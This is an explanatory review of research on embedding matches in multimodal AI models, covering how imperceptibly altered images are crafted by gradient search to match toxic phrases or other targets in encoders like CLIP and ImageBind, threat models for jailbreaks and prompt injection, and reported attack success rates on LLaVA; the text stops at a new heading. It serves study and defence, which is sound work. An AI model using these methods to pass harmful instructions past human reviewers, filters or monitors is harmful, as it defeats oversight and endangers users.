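# When a harmless-looking input reads as a harmful instruction: embedding matches and the oversight of AI systems

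## What does it mean for two inputs to be the same to a model?

An AI model that accepts pictures, sounds or text first uses an encoder to convert each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and does all its later work on those numbers. Two inputs that seem to a person to have nothing in common can have equal or nearly equal embeddings. Some such pairs occur by chance in ordinary photo collections, and researchers can also create them deliberately. These pairs matter for the oversight of AI systems because a reviewer approves a picture based on what a person can see in it, while the model's answer depends on the picture's embedding.

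Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, made three versions of a photograph of a strawberry. They altered each one too slightly for a viewer to notice, but enough to bring its embedding close to that of a different phrase from a collection of toxic comments. They then had ImageBind, a published model that places images, text and sounds in a shared embedding space, pick the best-fitting label for each version. ImageBind gave each strawberry the phrase the researchers had targeted, as it did for every toxic phrase they tried. Photographs of a cauliflower, altered in the same way, got the same three labels. In a milder example, altered street photographs of a stop sign, a road intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel were all labelled as the sign "speed limit 70".

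### From pixels to an answer

ImageBind only had to choose a label. A chatbot that discusses a picture has more parts, and LLaVA, an open system that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, shows them clearly. It is a multimodal model, meaning a language model that also accepts images, audio or video (images, in this case). *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) traces the path. LLaVA crops the picture to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches. An encoder called CLIP turns these into 576 embeddings, one per patch. CLIP's numbers are not in the format that the language model uses for words, so a projection layer (some papers say adapter) converts each one into a vector of the right length. In the original design this step is a single matrix multiplication,

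H = W · Z,

where Z holds the encoder's output, W is a matrix that the developers train, and H holds the resulting "visual tokens". These have the same length as the embeddings of words. LLaVA places them in one row with the tokens of the user's text, sometimes in front and often, according to *LLaVA-Mini* (2025), in the middle of the instruction. The language model writes its answer from that row and never has the pixels.

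Developers train the projection layer on captioned pictures. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), they freeze the encoder and the language model and adjust only the layer between them, until the language model can reproduce a picture's caption from its visual tokens. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) still describes the typical design as a pretrained vision model joined to a pretrained language model by an adapter.

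### How CLIP places pictures near captions

CLIP comes from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), and its training explains why a picture can be "near" a phrase at all. It consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text, which its developers trained together on 400 million pictures with their captions. Training goes through the pairs in batches. For a batch of N pairs it compares every image with every caption, which gives an N × N grid of scores, and then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N wrong pairings score lower. The score rests on cosine similarity, a measure of how far two embeddings u and v point the same way:

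cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. After this training, CLIP can label a picture without further training by embedding each candidate label as text and picking the one whose embedding is closest to the picture's. ImageBind, whose image and text encoders come from the same family, labelled the strawberry this way.

Training rewards the model for placing an image closer to its own caption than to other captions, which it can do while leaving the image and its caption some distance apart. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) found that the average similarity between photographs and their correct labels in ImageBind was about 0.29. They then altered photographs to match randomly chosen labels, with a perturbation budget (the largest change allowed to any pixel or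 sound sample) of 16/255 of the full brightness range. The altered photographs had an average similarity of 0.96 to those labels. An altered photograph of something else can therefore be much closer to the word "dog" than a typical photograph of a dog is.

### One summary or several hundred tokens

Papers on this subject use "the embedding of an image" for two things. CLIP's image encoder produces a global embedding, which summarises the whole picture, and a set of patch-level embeddings. Labelling and image search use the global embedding. ImageBind's global embedding has 1,024 numbers, computed from the 150,528 numbers in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels. LLaVA's language model instead receives the 576 patch embeddings, after projection. The count depends on the design, and LLaVA-Mini reduces it to a single visual token.

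Two pictures can have almost identical summaries and still differ in their patches. The clearest evidence is in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, which used pairs of photographs that show an object on the left in one and on the right in the other. The two summaries in a pair had an average similarity above 0.99, and CLIP did no better than chance at telling left from right. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same CLIP encoder, got nearly all of them right. The later version of the study, *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2025), attributes the difference to several design choices, including the use of patch tokens, information about each patch's position, and the way the user's question changes the weight given to different patches.

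An earlier paper, *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), had suggested the opposite. It searched ordinary image collections for pairs that CLIP rated above 0.95 in similarity but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, rated below 0.6. It then posed 300 easy questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. Among the multimodal models of the time, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat random guessing, and LLaVA-1.5 tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP (a correlation above 0.7, though over only nine kinds). These error rates are for models from 2023 and should not be read as a description of current ones. The two papers' results are probably compatible. A near-match in the summary embedding suggests that the encoder has recorded some detail faintly, and whether a language model can still recover it depends on the detail and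 the model. Because a pair can match in CLIP's embedding but not in DINOv2's, saying that two inputs "match" means little without naming the embedding.

### Exact and approximate matches

An embedding match is a pair of different inputs, x and t, whose embeddings f(x) and f(t) under an encoder f are equal (an exact match) or very close (an approximate match). Here x is the input that a person looks at, and t is the target, the input whose embedding x matches. Some papers call this a collision. Each study chooses how close the embeddings must be, usually by setting a threshold on cosine similarity. A cosine similarity of 1 does not guarantee an exact match, because two embeddings can point in the same direction but differ in length. However, a component that uses only the direction will treat them alike.

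Approximate matches are common enough to collect in bulk. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) searched for pairs of captions that would suit different pictures but that CLIP's text encoder embeds almost identically. It found 2,131,440 such pairs among the 616,767 captions in the MS-COCO image collection. Only about one in 90,000 possible pairs qualified, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of captions, so a large collection can contain many matches even when they are rare.

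Exact matches matter mostly because of what they imply. Let g be any component that comes after the encoder: a labeller, a projection layer with a language model behind it, a filter. If f(x) = f(t), then

g(f(x)) = g(f(t)).

The proof relies only on g computing the same thing whenever it is given the same numbers, so it holds for every g, including components that nobody has built yet. If g also takes a question q from the user, the results for x and t are the same for every q. If g picks its words partly at random, each answer has the same probability for x as for t. Training the language model further to refuse harmful requests cannot separate x from t as long as the encoder stays the same. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) calls the set of all inputs with the same embedding an equivalence class, and argues that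 predicting how a model will generalise requires knowing these classes.

The argument has conditions, and real systems do not always meet them:

- **g must get nothing except f(x).** A system that also runs a second encoder, or passes along text that separate software has extracted from the picture, gives later components another way to tell x from t. The match then has to hold for everything they receive.
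- **x and t must enter by the same door.** CLIP puts pictures and phrases in one space, so an image can match a phrase there. But text typed to LLaVA does not go through CLIP. It goes through the language model's own word embeddings. A picture whose CLIP summary matches a sentence is thus not equivalent, for LLaVA, to someone typing that sentence.
- **The match must be exact.** For an approximate match there is only a bound. If g never magnifies a difference by more than a factor L, then ‖g(f(x)) − g(f(t))‖ ≤ L ‖f(x) − f(t)‖. Where L is small, or one label leads the rest by a wide margin, the outputs will agree. A large L leaves room for them to differ, and the left-and-right photographs are a case where they did.

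Two inputs can also be the same to one encoder and different to another. Gideoni and colleagues give the example of two city photographs. DINOv3, a vision-only encoder, gives them a similarity of 0.96, while a text encoder gives their captions, which describe red double-decker buses and a spire at night, only 0.44. Zhang and colleagues tested photographs altered to match an attacker's target in ImageBind's embeddings. When they generated new images from those embeddings, a separate image classifier recognised the target in 64% of them and the original subject in none. But the classifier encodes pictures differently from ImageBind, and when applied directly to the altered photographs, it never named the target and named the original subject 77% of the time, against 85% before alteration.

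### How this differs from an ordinary adversarial example

Researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. These altered pictures, called adversarial examples, are usually made to change one classifier's output. To get a cat labeled as a dog, the attacker only needs to push the picture across the boundary between the two classes, so the network's internal representation of it may be unlike that of any real dog. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) called these label adversaries and contrasted them with feature adversaries, which are pictures altered until a layer inside the network responds much as it does to some other picture. Although they had not aimed to change the label, the network assigned the altered picture to the other picture's class in 95% of 100 random pairs.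 The altered pictures' representations also sat among those of natural images and were not obviously unusual.

Replacing the classifier may stop a label adversary, but it does nothing against an embedding match if the new classifier works from the same embedding. Salman and colleagues conclude that their altered pictures will look the same to any downstream model. They checked this only with ImageBind's own labelling, so their conclusion is mainly an inference from the g(f(x)) argument. Zhang and colleagues tested more widely and found that their attack carried over to labelling, audio retrieval, image generation and text generation, even though they made the inputs without any knowledge of those tasks.

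### Who the attacker is, and who reads the input

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and who supplies the input. A user may upload an altered picture to get a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, which is a jailbreak. A stranger may also leave the picture on a web page or in an email that an assistant will later process for someone else. If the model follows instructions in the picture that it was only meant to read, that is prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues stress this second situation because assistants, search tools and recommender systems all process material that their users did not create.

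The other part is what the attacker knows of the system.

| Access | What the attacker has | What that allows |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The internals of every component, filters included | Aiming directly at the final answer |
| Encoder only | The encoder's internals, and nothing about what comes after it | Aiming at an embedding match |
| Queries only | The ability to submit inputs and look at the outputs | Searching by trial, often at a price per query |
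| None | No contact with the system beforehand | Making the input on a surrogate model, an open one that stands in for the target |

An input transfers if it was made on one model and also works on another. Terms vary, and Zhang and colleagues use "white-box" for the encoder-only row. That row matters because encoders are expensive to train and many developers reuse published ones, so an attacker may know the encoder of a product whose other parts are secret. An attack is adaptive if the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs around it. Studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's own criterion, and these criteria differ a good deal. Salman and colleagues count a wrong label from ImageBind as a success, which is very different from a chatbot carrying out an instruction.

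Besides the model, a person and a content filter (an automatic check that allows or blocks an input or output) may examine the same input. When the model is an agent that acts over many steps, there may also be a monitor, a person or second model that watches what the agent reads and does and can raise an alarm. The person judges the input by the visible picture. If the filter uses the same embedding as the model and x matches t exactly, a filter that would block t will also block x, however innocent x looks. If the filter has its own encoder, its result may well match the person's judgment, and it may allow a picture of a strawberry that the model processes as something else.

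A filter or model can also make the opposite mistake and classify a harmless scene as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues altered thermal-camera pictures of streets so that their embeddings matched the phrase "A criminal with a gun". A language model working from ImageBind's embeddings described something unsafe in about two-thirds of cases, and in none with the unaltered pictures.

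## How are matching inputs found, and why do they exist?

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights in many small steps so that its outputs contain less error. Researchers find embedding matches with much the same mathematics, except that they leave the network alone and adjust the picture. They take a photograph x and a target t, and look for a change δ to the pixels that minimises

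L(δ) = ½ ‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖².

This is half the squared distance between the altered picture's embedding and the target's, and it is zero when the two match exactly. The target can be another picture or, with ImageBind, a phrase. Salman and colleagues use this objective throughout. Zhang and colleagues instead minimise 1 − cos(f(x + δ), f(t)), which depends only on the directions of the two embeddings. They also fix a perturbation budget in advance.

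### Why gradients make the search easy

ImageBind receives a picture as 150,528 pixel values. Testing a small change to each one separately would take 150,528 runs of the encoder. The gradient of L lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which L would change if that value alone increased. Standard software computes the whole list in about the time of a few runs. An attacker who has the encoder's internals can use the gradient to move every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeat.

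This only works for inputs that can change by small amounts. A picture is still a picture after one pixel becomes 1% brighter, but no word lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog", so most of the work on embedding matches began with images.

For the squared-distance objective, the gradient has a simple form:

∇L = Jᵀ (f(x + δ) − f(t)).

J is the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. In ImageBind it has 1,024 rows, one for each number in the embedding, and 150,528 columns, one for each pixel value. If no row is a combination of the others, ∇L can be zero only when f(x + δ) equals f(t). Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the search therefore cannot get stuck before it reaches a match, although it can become slow. This may partly explain why Salman and colleagues report no failures on the pictures they tried.

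### A toy example

Suppose that a picture has only three pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and that an encoder turns them into a single number:

f(a, b, c) = 100a + b.

The photograph x = (0.50, 0.30, 0.10) has the embedding 50.3, and the target t = (0.52, 0.80, 0.90) has the embedding 52.8. The two pictures look different, mainly because of b and c. But the encoder weights a 100 times as heavily as b and gives c no weight, so raising a by 0.025 closes the gap. The altered picture (0.525, 0.30, 0.10) has the embedding 52.8 and still looks like x. Closing the gap with b instead would mean raising it by 2.5, which the limits on pixel values rule out.

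The altered picture has the same embedding as t, which looks nothing like it, so very different pictures can share an embedding. It also looks almost the same as x but has a different embedding, so nearly identical pictures can have quite different embeddings.

Different pictures can share an embedding because the encoder turns three numbers into one. Changing c has no effect, and changes in a and b can cancel. For example, raising b by 0.5 while lowering a by 0.005 leaves the embedding at 50.3. The large effect of a tiny change has a separate cause, the factor of 100. Without it, the encoder would be a + b, which still turns three numbers into one. But the embeddings of x and t would then be 0.80 and 1.32, and closing the gap would take a plainly visible change, such as raising both a and b by 0.26.

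### Counting dimensions in ImageBind

Real encoders are not linear, but close to any given picture they behave almost as if they were:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

To a first approximation, a small change δ leaves the embedding unchanged if Jδ = 0. For ImageBind, this is a system of 1,024 equations in 150,528 unknowns, so its solutions form a space of at least 150,528 − 1,024 = 149,504 dimensions. This null space contains the directions in which a picture can change without changing its embedding. That leaves at most 1,024 independent directions in which the embedding responds.

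The count applies only near x, because J changes as the picture changes. Salman and colleagues describe picture space as a patchwork in which each patch has its own flat null space. A path that passes from one patch's null space into the next can end at a picture that looks nothing like the first while the embedding stays nearly the same.

However, the dimension count alone is no cause for alarm, because it guarantees matches for every encoder that puts out fewer numbers than it takes in, including an ideal one. An ideal encoder would give the same embedding to two photographs of a dog that differ only in the blades of grass behind it. Salman and colleagues note that ignoring irrelevant changes lets a model handle new pictures, and that the harm comes when pictures with different content get matching embeddings. Researchers have to measure how small a change produces a match and whether a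 person would find it strange.

### What Salman, Shams and Liu measured

Salman and colleagues computed the singular values of ImageBind's Jacobian for individual photographs. Each singular value belongs to one direction in picture space and gives the factor by which the encoder stretches a small step in that direction. The encoder stretched steps in a few directions much more than in the rest. They then moved the pictures along these directions and measured how far the embeddings moved. The distances agreed well with the singular values, so the linear approximation is good close to a photograph.

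They also compared how fast the embedding changes along three kinds of direction:

| Direction of the change | Speed of the embedding's change, relative to the null space |
|---|---|
| Random, within the null space | 1 |
| Random, among all directions | about 100 |
| Chosen by the matching gradient | about 10,000 |

These matches are hard to find by accident because a random change to an image moves its embedding much less than a well-chosen change of the same size. A random change to the image's 150,528 numbers lies almost entirely in the null space, with only about 0.7% of its squared length, on average, in the 1,024 directions that affect the embedding. A well-chosen change would move the embedding about 12 times as far as a random one if the encoder were equally sensitive in all 1,024 directions, and nearly 400 times as far if it were sensitive in only one. The measured factor of about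 100 fits an encoder with a few dominant directions. Adding random noise to photographs, a common way to test a model, therefore reveals very little about what an attacker can do.

Salman and colleagues used the matching objective to give pictures of a church, golf carts, a flower pot, a cauliflower and a strawberry the same embedding as a photograph of a boy holding a fish. They could also start from pure noise. Several other vision encoders, including BEiT and Swin, gave similar results.

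Their largest test is in a companion paper, *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (Salman, Shams and colleagues, 2024), which used Imagenette, a collection of 13,394 photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. ImageBind labelled 99.38% of them correctly. The researchers then altered every photograph nine times, each time to match a typical picture from one of the other classes. ImageBind labelled none of the about 120,000 altered pictures correctly. The paper presents this as a fall in accuracy from over 99% to 0%, which is a little misleading, since the researchers built every altered picture to fail and nobody would meet such a set by chance. The result is better read as showing that every photograph in the collection has pictures close to it that ImageBind assigns to each of the other nine classes.

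### Matching a picture to a phrase

*Unaligning Everything*, the source of the strawberry example, also used text as the target instead of a picture. Salman and colleagues tested 992 toxic phrases: 68 of one token (a word or part of a word), 332 of two tokens and 592 of three. They report a success rate of 100% for each length. The average change to the picture, measured as a Euclidean length, was about half as large for three-token phrases as for one-token phrases (0.47 against 0.98). They do not explain why longer phrases needed smaller changes.

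The 100% success rate means that ImageBind, given an altered picture and a list of candidate phrases, always ranked the intended phrase first. The researchers had also used ImageBind to make the matches, so the same encoder both produced and tested them. The intended phrase only had to rank above the others on the list, and it did so easily, because the altered pictures were closer to their own phrases than any two of the toxic phrases were to each other. When one strawberry photograph was matched to each of the 68 single-token phrases, ImageBind's probabilities were all very near 0 or 1.

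The experiment is good evidence that a picture can be made to match ImageBind's embedding of an arbitrary short phrase, but it does not test whether the picture would also match that phrase in a different encoder.

### When a forged pair is closer than a true one

Zhang and colleagues ran their test with randomly chosen labels at several perturbation budgets. They had full access to the encoder and used 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. With ImageBind they obtained these results:

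| Photographs | Average similarity to the label | Share given that label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct label | 0.29 | 67% |
| Unaltered, wrong label | 0.09 | 0% |
| Altered by up to 1/255, wrong label | 0.57 | 93% |
| Altered by up to 4/255, wrong label | 0.87 | 100% |
| Altered by up to 16/255, wrong label | 0.96 | 100% |

A budget of 1/255, the smallest an ordinary image file allows, lets each colour value move by one brightness level out of 256. Even so, the altered photographs were twice as close to the wrong labels as real photographs were to the right ones, and ImageBind gave them the wrong label more reliably than it gave unaltered photographs the right one. AudioCLIP, another encoder for images, text and sound, showed the same pattern, though its similarities are weaker overall. Its correct pairs averaged 0.14, while forged pairs averaged 0.36 at 1/255 and 0.78 at 16/255.

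A forged pair can be closer than a true one because CLIP's training only has to make the right caption score higher than the wrong ones. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews evidence that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie in largely separate regions, and that the main cause is the training objective rather than a lack of training or poorly matched data. Real photographs therefore lie some distance from every phrase, which leaves the space near a phrase mostly empty, and a picture can be altered so that its embedding falls there.

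The score means little by itself. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) found that under one version of CLIP, photographs score about 0.3 against a vague description such as "an image of a cat", while white noise scores about 0.25.

If a system treats similarity as confidence, raising the minimum score for accepting a caption would exclude genuine photographs long before forged ones. A search engine that ranks pictures by their similarity to a query would likewise put a forged picture of a dog above all the real ones. Zhang and colleagues doubt that finer control over the embeddings would solve this, because true pairs are so far apart that an attacker has plenty of room to make a closer match.

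### Older explanations

None of this explains why training produces encoders that respond so strongly to changes people cannot see. Researchers have proposed many causes since they first noticed the problem in 2013, but they have not reached a consensus. They developed most of these explanations for image classifiers, and applying them to embeddings takes an extra step.

Jacobsen and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks are invariant to too much, meaning that a picture's content can change while the network's output stays the same. In 2020, Tramèr, Jacobsen and others described a related trade-off, which Zhang and colleagues extend to embeddings. Suppose a developer trains an encoder to give nearly the same embedding to any two pictures that differ by less than a fixed limit. If the limit is small, an attacker can make a slightly larger change, but if it is large, the encoder will give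 matching embeddings to pictures that show different things. Zhang and colleagues give a pair of counterexamples for which no single limit works, measuring each change by the largest difference in any pixel. A change of more than 0.3 can leave a picture looking much the same, while a different change of less than 0.3 turns it into a visibly different picture.

Two results from 2025 suggest that the invariance is narrower than it sounds. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* took the CLIP embeddings of 200 photographs and used an image generator to make new pictures with nearly the same embeddings. Such generators strongly favour natural-looking pictures, and with that restriction the results closely resembled the originals. Some had errors, such as a wolf with impossible anatomy, but on the whole CLIP's embedding seems to determine what a natural-looking picture shows. The strange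 matches seem to depend on faint patterns that ordinary photographs do not contain.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compared two kinds of encoder by starting from a noisy grey picture and searching, without an image generator, for one that matched a given embedding. For standard CLIP, the search produced pictures that nobody could interpret. For a version of CLIP trained to withstand small alterations, it recovered the original subject, its colours and even small text, although the embedding consisted of only 640 numbers. The robust encoder also compresses its input enormously, so the number of dimensions cannot be what makes matches look strange, whereas training makes a large difference. However, each search finds only one match, and a determined attacker might still find odder ones.

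Another explanation is that the encoder responds to real patterns that people do not notice. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Photographs contain faint regularities that help predict the label, and a network trained only for accuracy will use them. In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so that a network assigned them to the wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. Every label looked wrong to people, but the new network did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must have carried real information about the class. On this account, an altered picture of a strawberry contains faint but real signs of its target. Salvatore and colleagues object that such patterns cannot be a full explanation, because networks trained to withstand alterations differ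 from ordinary ones in more than the use of a few patterns.

Salman and colleagues suggest a cause of their own, which they call plausible but do not test: transformers, the type of network in ImageBind's encoders, can give two inputs similar embeddings without requiring the inputs to be aligned. They add that a component sensitive to alignment might help. They also point out that even the largest dataset covers the space of possible pictures very sparsely, but they use this to explain how a model with such matches can still do well on benchmarks, not why the matches exist. Roughly, if each pixel value could only be on or off, CLIP's 400 million training pictures would be enough to try every combination of just 28 of ImageBind's 150,528 input values. Theoretical work by Schmidt and colleagues in 2018 suggests that a shortage of data may be part of the cause. In a simplified setting, they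 found that learning to withstand alterations takes far more examples than learning to be accurate, and that the extra requirement grows with the number of dimensions. But sparse coverage explains only why training leaves mistakes uncorrected, not why an encoder is so easy to steer towards a chosen target in the places that training never reached. Researchers have also found adversarial examples among natural-looking pictures, which are the part of the space that training covers best.

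### More features than dimensions

A newer proposal starts from how networks store information. Networks seem to represent many properties of an input (researchers call them features) as directions in the space of their internal numbers. A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at right angles to each other. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition. When the network reads off feature j from its internal state h, it gets

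vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j,

where vⱼ is the feature's direction and aⱼ is how strongly the feature is present. The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are present at once. An attacker, however, can raise many features slightly. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with the target feature by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.1, the interference adds up to 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1. The network then reads the target feature as fully present in a picture that does not contain it at all.

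Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer in the training data increased superposition and made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks on attacked inputs made them harder to attack and reduced superposition. Vulnerability did not rise steadily with superposition, and it dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is weaker. Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis could test only how robustness to attack affects superposition, which they had to estimate indirectly. They still think superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

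Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, more cautiously describe superposition as sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. They used the overlaps in a small network to predict the most effective alteration, then compared it with those found by gradient search. The cosine similarity was 0.97 in networks with 6 classes and 2 dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes and 30 dimensions, while random alterations scored about zero. Image classifiers with an artificially narrow layer showed the same structure. If similar training data lead to similar overlaps, the theory would also explain why an altered picture sometimes works on a second network.

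Neither paper studied CLIP or ImageBind, so applying superposition to these models is an extrapolation. It probably does apply, since 1,024 numbers have to represent nearly everything a caption might mention.

Interference may explain how the target gets into the embedding, but it is less clear how information about the strawberry is lost. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, point to the network's layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices, and every such matrix shrinks some directions almost to nothing. They found that attacks meant only to spoil a model's description of a picture tend to push its internal representation into these directions, where later layers lose most of the information, even though this isn't part of the attack's objective. An attack designed explicitly to do this made the descriptions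 worse than six other attacks did. The effect was largest in Qwen2.5-VL, which has the largest share of such directions, and smallest in Gemma 3, which has the smallest share, but with only three models, that ordering could be a coincidence.

### How much of picture space counts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues studied how large the set of matching pictures is. They collected pictures with a CLIP score of at least 0.6 against a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom", about twice the score of a real photograph. These samples varied across more than 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of bedrooms. The samples looked like noise to a person, and the set was just as large when a string of random letters replaced the phrase.

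They hypothesise that a set that spreads so widely passes close to every possible picture, so a small change can make any photograph match any phrase. They work this out for a simplified case in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space. The average squared distance from a random picture to the set is about (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. For small colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, D is 3,072. The squared distance is about 500 when d is small, nearly as much as between two random pictures, and falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions.

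The figure of 135,000 may partly reflect where the searches started. It measures how widely the samples spread, and the researchers started each search from random noise, which spreads in every direction. If a short step from the noise is enough to reach the set, the samples will keep most of the noise's spread. A second measure, which estimates how many directions one can move in while staying inside the set, gave only a lower bound of 3,450, still far above the value of about 45 for photographs.

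If the hypothesis is right, networks that are harder to fool should have smaller sets. This held across the 18 image classifiers tested. An ordinary classifier's set for a class such as "cat" spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while the most robust classifiers' sets spread over about 250, and random pictures lay farther away from them. This is a correlation, and it is partly true by definition, because a network that is hard to fool is one whose other classes are not close by. No one has yet shown that shrinking the sets directly would make a network robust.

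Still, the comparison fits the results on robust CLIP encoders. Some kinds of training make strange matches rarer, or at least harder to reach, so they are not an unavoidable result of turning many numbers into few. In one of the most robust of the 18 classifiers, a person could recognise the samples for horse, dog and deer, but their sets spread over 80 to 140 dimensions, against about 10 for real photographs. For almost all the other classes and networks, the samples still looked like noise.

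## Does a model obey an image that matches an instruction?

ImageBind only assigned the toxic phrase to the strawberry as a label. For an altered picture to cause harm through a chatbot, the language model has to recover the target's meaning from the visual tokens, act on that meaning instead of describing it, and not refuse. Researchers have measured these steps mostly on open models from 2023 and 2024, and many altered pictures fail at one of them.

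### The modality gap

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings the modality gap. CLIP places every embedding on a sphere of radius 1. For 5,000 photographs and their captions, the centre of the photographs' embeddings was 0.82 away from the centre of the captions'. Two photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.47, and two captions 0.51. A photograph and a fitting description typically score about 0.3, so a picture of a dog tends to be closer to a picture of a bridge than to the words "a dog".

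The gap exists before training starts. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and a different set of random weights produces a different cone. The outputs of CLIP's two encoders therefore start in separate cones, and the training objective keeps them apart. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes a pronounced gap as common in models of this type.

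An attacker can cross this gap, as the forged pairs in ImageBind showed, but the altered photograph's embedding then lies outside the region where the embeddings of ordinary photographs fall. LLaVA's projection layer was trained on ordinary pictures, so it may not turn such an embedding into anything the language model can use.

A second gap lies inside the language model, between visual tokens and the embeddings of typed words. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that, for most patches, the cosine similarity between the visual token and its nearest word embeddings was only about 0.1. By the model's last layer, however, many visual tokens corresponded to words that fitted their patch, so the language model seems to translate the tokens as it processes them. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that some of this alignment is already present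 at the input. According to *Mind the Gap No More* (2026), the second gap comes from joining a separately trained encoder to a language model, and models that represent images and text with one shared vocabulary do not have it.

Models also treat images and text differently when nobody is attacking them. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures of the same things, and accuracy fell in every model tested. Most of the loss came from errors in recognising what the pictures showed. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models often answer worse when a question is given as an image of text, mainly because they are less likely to reason step by step. So a picture that clearly conveys an instruction might not have the same effect as the typed instruction.

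The earliest attempt to match a typed prompt failed. In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) looked for pictures and sounds that LLaVA and a similar system, PandaGPT, would embed like a written prompt. They attributed the failure to the modality gap and to the limited size of the embedding. PandaGPT uses ImageBind, which summarises a whole picture in a vector no longer than the one PandaGPT's language model uses for a single token, so a twelve-token sentence does not fit. They added that users could no longer talk with the model about what a picture shows if its embedding had been replaced in this way.

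### A vague question about a hidden subject

In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) split a harmful request between text and a picture. The text was a vague question about whatever the picture showed. The picture supplied the harmful subject, but only through its embedding. They needed access to CLIP's internals but not to the language model.

The researchers compared four kinds of target for the picture's embedding. One was a harmful phrase, embedded with CLIP's text encoder. The other three were pictures of written words, of harmful objects, and of both together. For each of eight prohibited topics, the researchers used eight altered pictures and two questions. They put every combination to each of two models 25 times, for a total of 6,400 queries. Three volunteers, who saw neither the pictures nor the questions, judged whether each answer was harmful, and they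 agreed closely with one another.

| Target of the altered picture | Success on LLaVA | Success on LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of written words | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of objects | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of both | 87.0% | 63.3% |

The sample is smaller than 6,400 queries suggests, because the queries reuse the same pictures. If the researchers divided the pictures evenly, each row is based on only 16. Even so, the difference between the first row and the others is far too large to be due to chance.

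Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to the modality gap. They suspect that a picture matched to a phrase lies far from real pictures in the embedding space, so the language model receives an input unlike those it was trained on. The number of tokens may also matter. CLIP's text encoder produces one vector for a phrase, so matching it fixes only the picture's summary embedding and largely leaves open the patch embeddings that LLaVA uses. For either reason, a chatbot may fail to interpret a picture that ImageBind labels with a toxic phrase.

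When the target was a picture, an altered image that matched it conveyed much of the target's content to the model. LLaVA discussed one altered picture for a whole conversation as though it showed the target, a man riding a bicycle. Shayegani and colleagues note that LLaMA-Adapter V2 understands images less well. Its lower rates are therefore probably not a sign that it was safer, since a model cannot answer a question about a subject it has not recognised.

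The paper calls its pictures "benign-looking", but the evidence for this is thin. Some searches began from an ordinary photograph, and others could begin from a white background or random noise. The paper gives no perturbation budget and reports no test in which people looked at the pictures. It also mentions visible noise as a possible reason for an odd word in one of LLaVA's answers. Its success rates therefore do not apply to photographs that a careful viewer would accept as unaltered.

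### Reading an instruction without following it

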